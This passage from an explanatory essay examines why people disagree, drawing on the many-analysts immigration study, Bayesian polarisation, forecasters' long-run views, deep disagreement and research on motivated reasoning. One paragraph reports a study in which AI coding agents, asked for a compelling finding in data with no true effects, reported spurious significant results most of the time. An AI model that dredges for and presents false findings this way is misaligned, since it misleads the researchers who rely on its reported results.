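The percentages describe accuracy, not shares of disagreement. Most groups in the tournament put the probability of change too high, and a bias that everyone shares makes people less accurate without making them disagree. In the model, "noise" covers any variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, so it could include an eccentric theory about Syria that a forecaster held all year, or a hope that raised one forecast and lowered another. Some of the noise would therefore recur if people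 made the same forecast again. Still, Satopää and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simply averaging people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, as one would expect if many of their differences were errors in opposite directions.

### Unequal memory

Unequal reasoning ability could in theory keep people disagreeing for ever, even if they kept receiving the same evidence. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) models people who have to guess which of several possible states the world is in. Each person has a fixed number of memory states, which are rough impressions such as "probably the first state". New evidence can move a person from one impression to another, but they can't keep a tally of all the evidence they have seen.

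Someone who followed Bayes's rule with unlimited memory would eventually learn the truth. People with limited memory do nearly as well if they have many memory states for each possibility, and they end up agreeing. When a problem is too complex for their memory, it can be best to ignore some possibilities and concentrate on the rest. Leung describes two teammates who are each confident of their own ability and use their memory to judge the other's. When the team keeps doing badly, each blames the other, and more bad results don't resolve the disagreement.

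These teammates ignore different possibilities. Leung also proves that two people who start with the same prior and see the same endless series of public evidence can end up in lasting disagreement because one has more memory than the other, not simply because memory is limited.

The agreement theorems don't rule this out, because neither person can do the calculations that Bayes's rule requires. But people in the model see only the evidence and never hear each other's conclusions. If Ben knew that Anna had the better memory, he could ask what she thought. The proof also shows only that such disagreements are possible. To find out whether skill explains real disagreements, researchers have to give many people the same evidence.

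### Seventy-three teams and one question

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran the largest such experiment on a political question, reported in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They asked 161 social scientists in 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Of the participants, 83% had taught data analysis, and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method.

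Every team received figures on immigration to 31 countries and answers from a long-running international survey that asked people in those countries about the government's role in six areas of social policy. The teams first reproduced an earlier study that had found no general effect. Each team then designed its own analysis and submitted the plan before running it. Breznau and colleagues promised every team authorship of the final paper whatever it found, so nobody needed a striking result.

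Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. With each team weighted equally, the effect of immigration was not distinguishable from zero in slightly more than half of the estimates. In about a quarter, immigration significantly reduced support for social policy, and in 17% it significantly increased support. Some teams reached separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with the data in 12.

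Breznau and colleagues tested whether results differed because less expert teams chose worse methods, or because teams favoured methods that confirmed what they already believed. Neither expertise nor prior attitudes had a statistically significant association with the results. Breznau and colleagues also recorded 107 choices that several teams had made, such as which countries to include. Together, the choices they could identify as important explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the characteristics of the team members explained at most 1.2%, leaving more than 95% unexplained. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis accounted for only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions about it.

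The teams could change their analysis after seeing everyone else's results, but none chose to. Some had to correct their work when the organisers couldn't reproduce it, in several cases because of mistakes in the code. Mistakes were therefore one source of disagreement, and checking removed at least some of them.

This is good evidence that unequal expertise didn't cause most of the spread among these teams, but weaker evidence about skill in general. Nearly all the participants had advanced training, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a specialist argues with a beginner. And because nobody knows the right answer, the organisers couldn't score participants on accuracy, as forecasters are scored. They had to use a questionnaire about training and experience, which is a poorer measure of expertise.

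### What the unexplained variation was

Some of the teams were answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the experiment tested several hypotheses under one description. The teams could measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country or by how many had recently arrived, and support for social policy by attitudes to areas such as jobs, pensions or housing. Recent arrivals might reduce support for public housing without affecting support for pensions. If one team reported the result for housing and another the result for pensions, they would seem to disagree about "the effect of immigration" although both were right.

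In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) say they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. That defends the experiment as a picture of how research works, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. However, the known choice of survey question or immigration measure explained little of the variation by itself.

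One can also ask how much a single analyst's answer would vary if they did the job again from the beginning. People remember what they did the first time, but AI agents can start afresh. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same hypothesis and survey data to two AI systems that write and run their own code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each did the task 20 times with identical instructions and no memory of its earlier attempts. The table compares their estimates with those of 20 of the human teams, chosen at random:

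| Analysts | Significantly negative | No clear effect | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Codex, 20 runs | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Code, 20 runs | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |

Each run produced several estimates, so part of this spread lies within runs, but the runs also differed from one another. One Claude Code run tested 14 statistical models and another tested 107. A tenth of the runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, while most did not. All the runs had the same ability and training, so unequal skill can't explain why they disagreed. People may vary for other reasons, but the experiment shows that chance can produce opposite conclusions on this question.

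Chance errors can also have larger effects if analysts look at several results and report the most impressive. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would produce a statistically significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. Two analysts working this way on different samples could easily report opposite effects where none exists. The human teams had to submit their plans in advance, which should have limited this problem, but few people do the same when they look up evidence for an argument.

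### Whether politics shaped the results

Breznau later came to a different view of the experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), written with the economist George Borjas. They used what the researchers had said about immigration law before the experiment began to class 31 teams as favourable to immigration and nine as opposed to it. Of the opposed teams' estimates, 11.9% were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% of the favourable teams' estimates. The average estimates of the two groups differed only slightly, but when Borjas and Breznau compared teams with similar disciplinary backgrounds, the gap widened to the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all estimates.

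The teams seem to have reached these results through their choice of methods. Borjas and Breznau found that about two-thirds of the gap was accounted for by combinations of five decisions, including whether to merge the survey questions into one scale and whether to use the 2016 data. They argue that the original analysis missed the effect because it held such decisions constant. That would be like testing whether strict teachers give lower marks by comparing only teachers who deduct the same number of points for each mistake.

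This can't be the whole reason for the different findings, since the 2022 paper also reported that attitudes had no significant simple correlation with the results. The effect of ideology appears clearly only after adjusting for discipline, and Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) criticize that adjustment in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. A team with a unique mix of disciplines drops out of the calculation because there is no similar team to compare it with. Four teams, with 80 estimates that went against the ideology hypothesis, dropped out this way. Auspurg and Brüderl call this a coding error and report that the effect is no longer statistically significant once they correct it.

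Both sides tried many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a fairly lenient test of significance. Their critics ran 84. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which quotes the critics at length, the effect was significant only in the original version and two close variants. These totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because hundreds of analyses can all be wrong if they share one questionable decision.

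In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions. Another version of the reply, by Breznau and Borjas (2026), adds that the critics have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one unreliable, which suggests that the critics may be biased themselves. If the critics mostly check studies that already look doubtful, that would be a more innocent explanation for their record. As in many arguments, one side alleges a mistake and the other alleges bias, even though all four are experienced researchers with the same data.

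The result depends on how one classifies four of the 71 teams, so it is weak evidence that ideology mattered. It does not show that ideology had no effect either, because nine teams are too few to detect a modest one. Borjas and Breznau call their findings exploratory and note that some participants may have hidden their opposition to immigration. It is also not obvious which answer each side would want. A reader of the blog post remarks that some libertarians favour immigration because it might reduce support for social programmes.

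Even if the effect is real, it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Ideology, statistical skill, knowledge of the topic, team size and discipline together accounted for about 7% of the variation in the estimates in the analysis with the widest gap between the two groups.

### Intelligence and taking sides

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found little sign that intelligence helps people notice when they are favouring their own side. In *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability* (2007), they asked more than 1,400 university students to judge factual claims related to their own habits or beliefs, such as smoking or religion. Students with different habits or beliefs judged the claims differently, and these differences were about as large among students with high cognitive ability as among the rest.

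University students vary less in ability than the whole population, which makes any effect of intelligence harder to detect. Bias may not explain all of the gaps between groups, since a religious student and an atheist have probably read different books and known different people.

Whatever caused the gaps, the result counts against explaining a disagreement between two camps by saying that one has smarter people. In Dan Kahan's experiment on numeracy, the most numerate partisans were the furthest apart. So Ben may score higher than Anna on an intelligence test and still be no less inclined to defend the programme he wrote. A record of his forecasts about other reading programmes would be a better reason to trust him, provided it included programmes he had hoped would fail.

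## Different starting assumptions

Anna and Ben may have the same evidence, mean the same thing by "works" and reason equally well, but still disagree because they started with different assumptions. In the school test-score example, Anna ended at 90% and Ben at 20% only because their priors differed. Both followed the laws of probability, but that doesn't show that both were reasonable.

### Whether evidence allows more than one answer

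Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defines uniqueness as the claim that a rational person with a given body of evidence can take only one attitude towards any proposition. If uniqueness is true, then when two people with the same evidence disagree, at least one of them is not being rational. Permissivists reject uniqueness, so they need only think that evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude.

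Permissivists differ on how much disagreement the same evidence allows. Two friends who are 70% and 90% confident that Peter will come to their party both expect him, and many philosophers would accept that both are reasonable. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* opposes only the stronger claim that the same evidence can permit one person to believe something and another to believe the opposite. Something close to this stronger claim would have to be true for Anna and Ben both to be reasonable.

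Schoenfield borrows an example from Gideon Rosen, who thinks that paleontologists can study the same evidence carefully and still reasonably disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. To the objection that no two paleontologists have the same evidence, Schoenfield answers that the relevant evidence is in books and papers, which are easy to share. If every difference in people's lives counted as relevant, we could no longer say that a paleontologist knows more about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio. This is a good reason not to count every difference in experience, but experts' relevant evidence may be harder to share than she assumes, as King's example of the two metaphysicians suggests.

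Her other argument is that nothing seems to determine a single right answer. If uniqueness is true and rational credences are exact, there is one correct credence that more than 300 elephants exist. There is also some number of observed black ravens, say 28, that is just enough to justify believing that all ravens are black. General advice such as "prefer the best explanation" is too vague to fix these numbers. A defender of uniqueness could reply that the one rational attitude is a range of credences, but the range would need exact endpoints.

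Roger White's main objection to permissivism, in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), is that it makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Whether she studied the evidence for a week or took a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random, she would end up with a belief the evidence permits. If she thinks studying the evidence is no more likely than the pill to lead her to the truth, it is hard to see why she should trust the result.

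Schoenfield replies that the juror doesn't think the two beliefs are equally likely to be true. Everyone has epistemic standards, which for a Bayesian are her priors and the way she would revise them. A person thinks her own standards are a good guide to the truth, even if she accepts that other standards are also reasonable. The juror should therefore refuse the pill, because it might give her a belief that is probably false by her own standards.

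Thomas Kelly defends permissivism by pointing out that people have two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, and may reasonably weigh them differently. Someone who most wants to avoid errors will suspend judgement where a bolder person believes. This explains how two people who are about equally confident in a claim can differ over whether to believe it, but it does much less to explain how one could be 90% confident and the other 20%.

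Schoenfield's reply shows that a permissivist need not think her own belief is as arbitrary as a coin toss. But Ben can say the same about his standards, and a parent who knows only that both sets of standards are reasonable has no basis for choosing between them. White's objection is therefore still serious when people hold opposite beliefs, though the elephant and raven examples make it hard to believe that evidence always fixes an exact credence. Even if permissivism is true, it may not show that both sides of a particular dispute are reasonable, and Walker argues in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* that it doesn't show this for many disputes in philosophy.

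### How the same evidence can push people apart

Different assumptions can also make people move in opposite directions when they learn the same thing. Suppose Anna and Ben are both 50% confident that the programme works, and a local journalist reports that it does. Anna thinks this journalist is right about such things 80% of the time, so her likelihood ratio for the report is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and her confidence rises to 80%. Ben thinks the journalist is right only 30% of the time, so his ratio is 0.3/0.7 and his confidence falls to 30%. If a second journalist, whom each trusts as much as the first, independently reports the same thing, Anna's confidence rises to 94% and Ben's falls to 16%.

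They had the same prior about the programme but different priors about the journalist, so they did not have a common prior in Aumann's sense. Ben must also think that the journalist is wrong more often than right, because if he thought the reports were no more accurate than a coin toss, he would stay at 50%. Ordinary distrust can therefore explain why someone ignores a source, but someone who moves away from what the source reports must believe that it is usually wrong.

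*Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that disagreements of this kind can last even when public information is abundant, if people disagree about how biased it is. The US Senate hearing of September 2018 may be an example. Christine Blasey Ford testified that Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the Supreme Court, had sexually assaulted her, and he denied it. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) compares polls from before and after the hearing. Beforehand, 32% of Americans believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Days later, 45% believed Ford and 33% believed Kavanaugh, with 73% of Democrats believing her and 74% of Republicans believing him. The polls don't show why opinion divided this way. Viewers may have started with different ideas about which witness had a reason to lie, but they had also heard days of commentary, and many wanted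 to believe one witness rather than the other.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence can push ideal reasoners' beliefs further apart. The evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 1 for one person and below 1 for the other. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so she becomes surer that Smith is the better player and he becomes less sure.

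The same evidence can't move two people's beliefs in opposite directions if it depends only on whether the claim is true and they agree on how it depends on that. They would have the same likelihood ratio, so they would move in the same direction whatever their priors. They can move in opposite directions when something else also affects the evidence, such as who is playing white. This can happen even if they agree completely on how the claim and the other factor affect the evidence, as long as they have different priors about that factor.

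Jern and colleagues give the example of two doctors whose patient has one of four diseases. L1 and L2 need one treatment, and Y1 and Y2 need another. A test names the correct disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The doctors see two test results, one naming L1 and the other Y1:

| Disease | Dr A's prior | Dr B's prior | Chance of these two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5% | 40% | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% |
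| L2 | 30% | 25% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| Y1 | 40% | 5% | 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% |
| Y2 | 25% | 30% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

Dr A starts out 65% sure that the patient has one of the Y diseases. Dr A then multiplies the prior probability of each disease by the chance of getting these results if the patient has it, and rescales so that the total is 100%. This raises the 65% to 82%. Dr B starts out 65% sure of an L disease, and the same calculation raises that to 82%. At least one of the results must be wrong, and each doctor has good reason to doubt the one that points to a disease he or she thought unlikely.

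Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by giving a similar problem to 417 people online. Some participants had priors that should have made them more certain. When reminded that the tests could not both be right, 43% of them became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group whose test results should have cancelled out. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain. People's priors influenced their conclusions in the right direction, but many participants did not update their beliefs as Bayes's rule required.

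In simulations that Jern and colleagues also ran with randomly chosen probabilities, the beliefs of ideal reasoners moved apart in about 5% to 12% of cases with a suitable structure. This shows that the doctors' example isn't a fluke, though nobody knows how often real problems have that structure.

People who learn the same fact can even move apart on every issue they are discussing. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, imagines two people considering economic and immigration policy. One is 62.5% sure that the liberal policy is best on each issue, and the other is 62.5% sure that the conservative policy is. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The first person, who thought "both liberal" three times as likely as "both conservative", becomes 75% sure of the liberal policy on each issue. The second becomes 75% sure of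 the conservative policy on each.

The standard Bayesian account still rules out a familiar pattern, in which people can predict which way their opinions will shift. As Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization*, the account requires people's present opinion to match their best estimate of what they will rationally think later. Before the journalist writes anything, Ben can expect to end at 30% if the report is favourable and 70% if it is not, which averages to his present 50%. If he could predict that he would become more sceptical whatever the journalist wrote, he would be breaking Bayes's rule. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, but he has to reject the standard account to argue for it.

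### When more evidence brings people together

Evidence that moves both people in the same direction tends to overwhelm their priors, as a long enough run of rising test scores would do for Anna and Ben. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962, which Nielsen and Stewart discuss in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Unlike Aumann's theorem, it does not require a common prior. Its conditions are:

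1. Anna and Ben follow Bayes's rule and receive the same, ever-growing evidence.
2. That evidence would eventually settle every question they are considering.
3. Anna gives zero probability to everything to which Ben gives zero probability.

Anna must then be certain (that is, assign probability 1) that the largest gap between her credences and Ben's on any question will shrink towards zero. If the third condition also holds with their roles swapped, Ben must be certain of this too.

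Anna and Ben can meet the third condition even if one starts out 99% sure of something and the other 1%. But if Ben gives some possibility a probability of zero and Anna gives it one in a million, the condition fails, and no evidence will ever make him take that possibility seriously. Nielsen and Stewart point out that we can't forbid all such zeros as dogmatic, because a quantity on a continuous scale, such as the exact length of a boxing match, has too many possible values for each to get a positive probability. They conclude that rationality doesn't require people to meet the third condition. They proved that under a weaker condition, a person need only be certain that the two will either reach agreement or polarise.

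The second condition fails when some relevant question always stays open. To adapt an example from Nielsen and Stewart, suppose Anna is 10% sure and Ben 90% sure that a long-dead headmaster was left-handed. Before someone tosses a fair coin, they both consider the claim that either it will land heads and he was left-handed, or it will land tails and he was not. Both put this at 50%. The coin lands heads, and Anna drops to 10% while Ben rises to 90%. If no record of the headmaster's handwriting survives, they will stay at those figures however many coins they toss. The case is artificial, but readers of a journalist whose reports nobody can check are in the same position.

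Even when all the conditions hold, Blackwell and Dubins's result concerns an endless stream of evidence and puts no limit on how long agreement may take. It also gives Anna a reason to be certain that she and Ben will agree, but doesn't guarantee that they will. So the result gives people grounds for gathering more evidence together, but it doesn't show that two people who still disagree after an evening or even a career have been unreasonable.

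### Why economic forecasters disagree

Professional economic forecasters come closer than most people to meeting these conditions. They see the same official statistics every month, and they eventually find out who was right. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, studied a monthly survey of about 26 private-sector forecasters who predicted growth and inflation in the United States from 1991 to 2008. The forecasters predicted each year's figures up to 24 times, from two years before the end of that year to one month before. The table shows how widely their forecasts were spread, as an average standard deviation in percentage points:

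| Months before the end of the year | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The forecasters disagreed most about the distant future. This is evidence against the idea that different information caused their disagreement, because information about the current economy is less useful for forecasts further ahead. Suppose one forecaster has learned from her clients that business is unusually good this month. Growth tends to return to its average, and Patton and Timmermann calculate that less than a third of such a difference would remain after two years. If forecasters agreed about the average and differed only in their information, their long-range forecasts should have been close together.

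Forecasters who disagree about the average itself would produce the pattern in the table. In Patton and Timmermann's model, each forecaster combines two things:

forecast = w × own view of the long-run average + (1 − w) × forecast from current data

The weight w is large when the year is far off, because current data are then a poor guide, and it shrinks as figures for the year come in. Different long-run views therefore matter most in the earliest forecasts. The model also allowed forecasters to differ in their private information, but this added almost nothing to its fit for growth. Without different long-run views, the model fitted badly at all but the shortest horizons.

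The same forecasters also tended to stay on the same side from year to year. Those whose growth forecasts were in the highest third one year had a 63% to 66% probability of being there again the next, compared with 33% by chance. For inflation the figure was 67% to 70%. If the differences came from private information, different forecasters should make the high forecasts in different years, and if they came from noise, they should not persist. Patton and Timmermann saw no sign that the forecasters' beliefs converged over the 18 years.

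The evidence is weaker for inflation. In the last few months of the year, forecasters disagreed about it more than the model could explain, and the model failed a statistical test of its fit. The study also can't show where the long-run views came from. Patton and Timmermann suggest that forecasters may use different economic models, or average over different periods because they disagree about when the economy changed. If forecasters favour the period they have lived through, as American consumers seem to do with inflation, their different assumptions come partly from different experience. Some may also have had a reason to sound hopeful, since those surveyed included car makers, banks and a manufacturers' association.

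### Disagreements about what counts as evidence

Forecasters at least agree that the official statistics matter, but in some disputes people lack the shared beliefs and procedures that an argument needs. The philosopher Robert Fogelin called these disputes "deep disagreements" in 1985. Brössel and Eder discuss an example that goes back to the philosophers Michael Lynch and Duncan Pritchard. Marco, who grew up in a fundamentalist Christian community, believes that the earth is about 10,000 years old and that the Bible is a reliable source on its age. Marie believes that the earth is millions of years old and that life evolved by natural selection.

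Lynch describes such disputes as being about basic principles about which methods to trust. Pritchard, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, says they are about commitments that people have to take for granted before they can weigh any evidence. Either way, Marie can't easily argue for her method without using it. If she shows Marco the measured age of a rock, he will reject the measurement, and if he quotes Genesis, she will reject the source. They may even disagree about what they have experienced, as when one calls a vision a revelation and the other a hallucination.

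Brössel and Eder point out that the theorems about agreement and convergence leave little room for rational deep disagreement. Suppose Marco thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the Bible is wrong about the age of the earth. Twenty independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if it is wrong, would bring him to about even odds, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. To stay confident that the Bible is right, he must either give the alternative no chance at all or deny that the evidence is twice as probable if the Bible is wrong. He might say, for example, that God made the rocks look old, so they would look the same whether or not the Bible is right. If Marco treats every possible finding this way, the second of Blackwell and Dubins's conditions fails, because no evidence could settle the question for him.

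Marco's trust in the Bible plainly owes a great deal to his upbringing, but this difference in experience doesn't seem to explain his disagreement with Marie. As a child he heard many people say that the Bible is reliable, and they were right about most other things they taught him. If that counts as evidence, he can describe it to Marie, and they can discuss how strong it is. It seems weak, because parents who believed in a young earth would have taught him the same thing whatever the earth's age. Their teaching therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

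Marco's upbringing may instead have set his prior, the way Aaronson thinks a Sunday school teacher sets a pupil's. He would then have no evidence to share, and Marie could not resolve the disagreement by learning more about his childhood. Schoenfield argues that people who learn that their upbringing caused a belief need not become much less confident in it, as long as the evidence permitted the belief. This argument helps Marco only if his standards are reasonable, and a permissivist can deny that they are. Marco presumably doesn't think that growing up with some other scripture would make that scripture a reliable guide to the age of the earth.

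## Motivated reasoning

Marco may also want the Bible to be right about the age of the earth. If he changed his mind, he could lose the trust of his family and his church, whereas being wrong about the age of rocks does him no harm. People who accuse an opponent of motivated reasoning usually mean something like this. The accusation is often plausible, but researchers have found it hard to confirm, because someone who distrusts a source can behave exactly like someone who dislikes its message.

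### What motivated reasoning is

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the usual definition in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990): people "are more likely to arrive at conclusions that they want to arrive at". Any wish about the outcome can be the motive. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the research, gives the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is bad for her. She may resist the news because she enjoys coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how she sees herself. Psychologists disagree about whether motivated reasoning is always a response to a threat to self-image.

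People can't believe whatever they like. They want to feel objective, so they look for reasons that seem sound, and Hutmacher and colleagues cite evidence that they may give up a belief once the case against it becomes overwhelming. Motive can affect what people remember, what they choose to read, and how they judge what they read. According to the review, people remember welcome information only slightly better than unwelcome information, and the strength of their preference for reading welcome information varies a lot between studies. The evidence is clearest for judgement, where people may apply different standards to a study they dislike or simply look harder for its flaws.

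With two other common errors that Thaler discusses, his version of Bayes's rule becomes:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio + φ × (pull of the motive)

Someone who follows Bayes's rule has a = 1, b = 1 and no susceptibility to motives (φ = 0). If a is above 1, they rely too heavily on their prior beliefs, a form of confirmation bias. If b is below 1, they respond too little to evidence of any kind. The pull is positive if the person wants the claim to be true and negative if they want it to be false.

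Confirmation bias and motive often have the same effect, because people tend to believe what they would like to be true. But they can have opposite effects if, say, Ben's daughter is in the reading programme and he badly wants it to work but expects it to fail. Confirmation bias would make him too quick to dismiss good news about it, and motive would make him too quick to accept it. Kahan (2016) makes the same distinction in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*. In confirmation bias, people's earlier beliefs affect how much weight they give to new evidence, while in politically motivated reasoning, their loyalty to a group affects it.

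Errors caused by a lack of skill don't depend on what a person wants. If Ben is bad at reading tables, he will misread a table about skin cream as often as one about his daughter's school. Insincerity is misreporting a belief, which isn't an error of reasoning. For example, a man might tell a pollster that crime fell under his party's president while privately believing that it rose.

### Two studies of the death penalty

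In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on the subject, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states with different laws. The psychologists varied which method went with which result, so a better method couldn't explain why students preferred one study to the other.

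Both groups thought the study that supported their own view was more convincing and better conducted. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more strongly in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more strongly against it.

Students could rate the studies differently without being biased. Suppose half of all such studies are flawed and give a random answer, while the other half are always right. A study then has a 25% chance of finding no deterrence if the death penalty deters murder, and a 75% chance if it does not. A supporter who starts out 90% sure of deterrence should conclude that a study finding none is probably flawed, since the finding raises the chance of a flaw from 50% to 83%. For an opponent who starts out 20% sure, the same finding lowers that chance to 38%.

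But the supporter should still drop from 90% to 75%, and return to 90% after reading the other study, which has a ratio of 3. The prior odds already include his prior belief. If he also uses that belief to ignore the unwelcome study, he counts it twice and ends up surer than he began. Lord, Ross and Lepper made a similar criticism. They thought it reasonable to doubt a surprising study, but objected when the students then treated the evidence they still accepted as new support for the belief that had made them doubtful.

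Double counting is a mistake, but the students may have made it because they were very sure of themselves, not because they wanted a particular conclusion. The experiment is also weak evidence that their beliefs moved apart, because the students estimated afterwards how much their own attitudes had changed. Hutmacher and colleagues cite several later studies in which people did respond to evidence against their views.

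### The same figures about skin cream and guns

One might expect people who are good with numbers to be less prone to this. In the spring of 2013, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy and a table of figures to interpret. For some of them, the table described a trial of a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
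|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The figures suggest that the cream does harm, because 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. At first glance it seems to work, because the largest number is 223. Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for cities where crime had fallen or risen. In each version, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the right answer.

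Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. When the table was about skin cream, the most numerate people did best and politics made no difference. When it was about guns, people were more likely to get it right if the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this difference at 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 for people with high numeracy.

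"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively. When the obvious reading of a table of data about gun laws pleased them, they accepted it. When it didn't, they did the arithmetic and found that the obvious reading was wrong. Kahan thinks this can even be rational for an individual, because one voter's mistake about gun laws changes nothing, while a belief that seems disloyal to her friends may do her a lot of harm.

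The finding about numeracy became famous, but later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce it. Emil Persson and colleagues ran a large preregistered replication in 2021 and did not clearly find the same pattern. The original researchers had suggested that some replications failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. For *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand therefore used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. They covered gun control and four other divisive topics, including immigration and health care.

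People in this larger study were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But more numerate people did better whether they liked the answer or not, and the political gap was no wider among them. For gun control, the gap was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the other half. This reverses the original pattern, though the difference could be due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues list one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, six failures, and three mixed results, including Persson's.

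Some experiments with tables find no political gap. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and similar topics, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well. People also make many mistakes because such tables are hard to read. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults and found that accuracy was 75% higher when they showed the figures on number lines, including on political topics.

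Yu and Opfer found the well-known numeracy pattern when they sorted people by their earlier attitude to the issue, but not when they sorted them by political identity. This suggests that people may be checking results that surprise them rather than defending their political side. Someone who expects gun bans to reduce crime may sensibly recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, just as they would re-add a restaurant bill with a surprising total. Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for this by asking people about their prior beliefs. Accuracy was 6 points higher when the answer matched those beliefs, and still 8 points higher when it matched people's politics. But a few survey answers can't capture everything a person believes about immigration or taxes, so part of those 8 points may come from belief too.

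### Why distrust looks like motive

Most evidence for motivated reasoning has this weakness. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, show how the weakness affects research on climate change. Two people who doubt that humans are warming the planet might both dismiss a scientific report about it, one because he doesn't want the report to be true, and the other because he wants only to be right but has little trust in climate scientists. They reach the same conclusion, although in the formula the first has a motive that cancels out a high likelihood ratio and the second has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

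The news these two people choose doesn't show whether their reasoning is motivated either, because people tend to trust sources that share their views. Even a message that backfires is ambiguous evidence. In one experiment that Druckman and McGrath discuss, Republicans read one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None of the messages increased their support, and three reduced it. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but a listener can also reasonably do the opposite of what a speaker recommends if she thinks he is knowledgeable and has interests opposed to hers, much as Ben moved away from a journalist he thought was usually wrong.

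Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in 2020 that random assignment often fails to separate the effects of people's motives from those of their prior beliefs. An experimenter can randomly choose whether a Democrat reads that a gun law succeeded or failed. But Democrats and Republicans differ in both what they already believe and what they want, and either could explain why they react differently. Andrew Little, a political scientist, has argued that a motive can be mathematically equivalent to a different prior. If someone starts at even odds and his wish divides them by 36, he will reach the same conclusion as someone with no wishes who started at odds of 1:36.

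A report from a source he trusts could persuade the second sceptic, but the first would probably resist it no matter who wrote it.

One response is to measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy, some without knowing its result. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased ratings. This is better evidence for motive, but separate questions don't fully separate the two, since people may support a policy because they think it works, or think it works because they support it.

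### Messages with nothing to learn from

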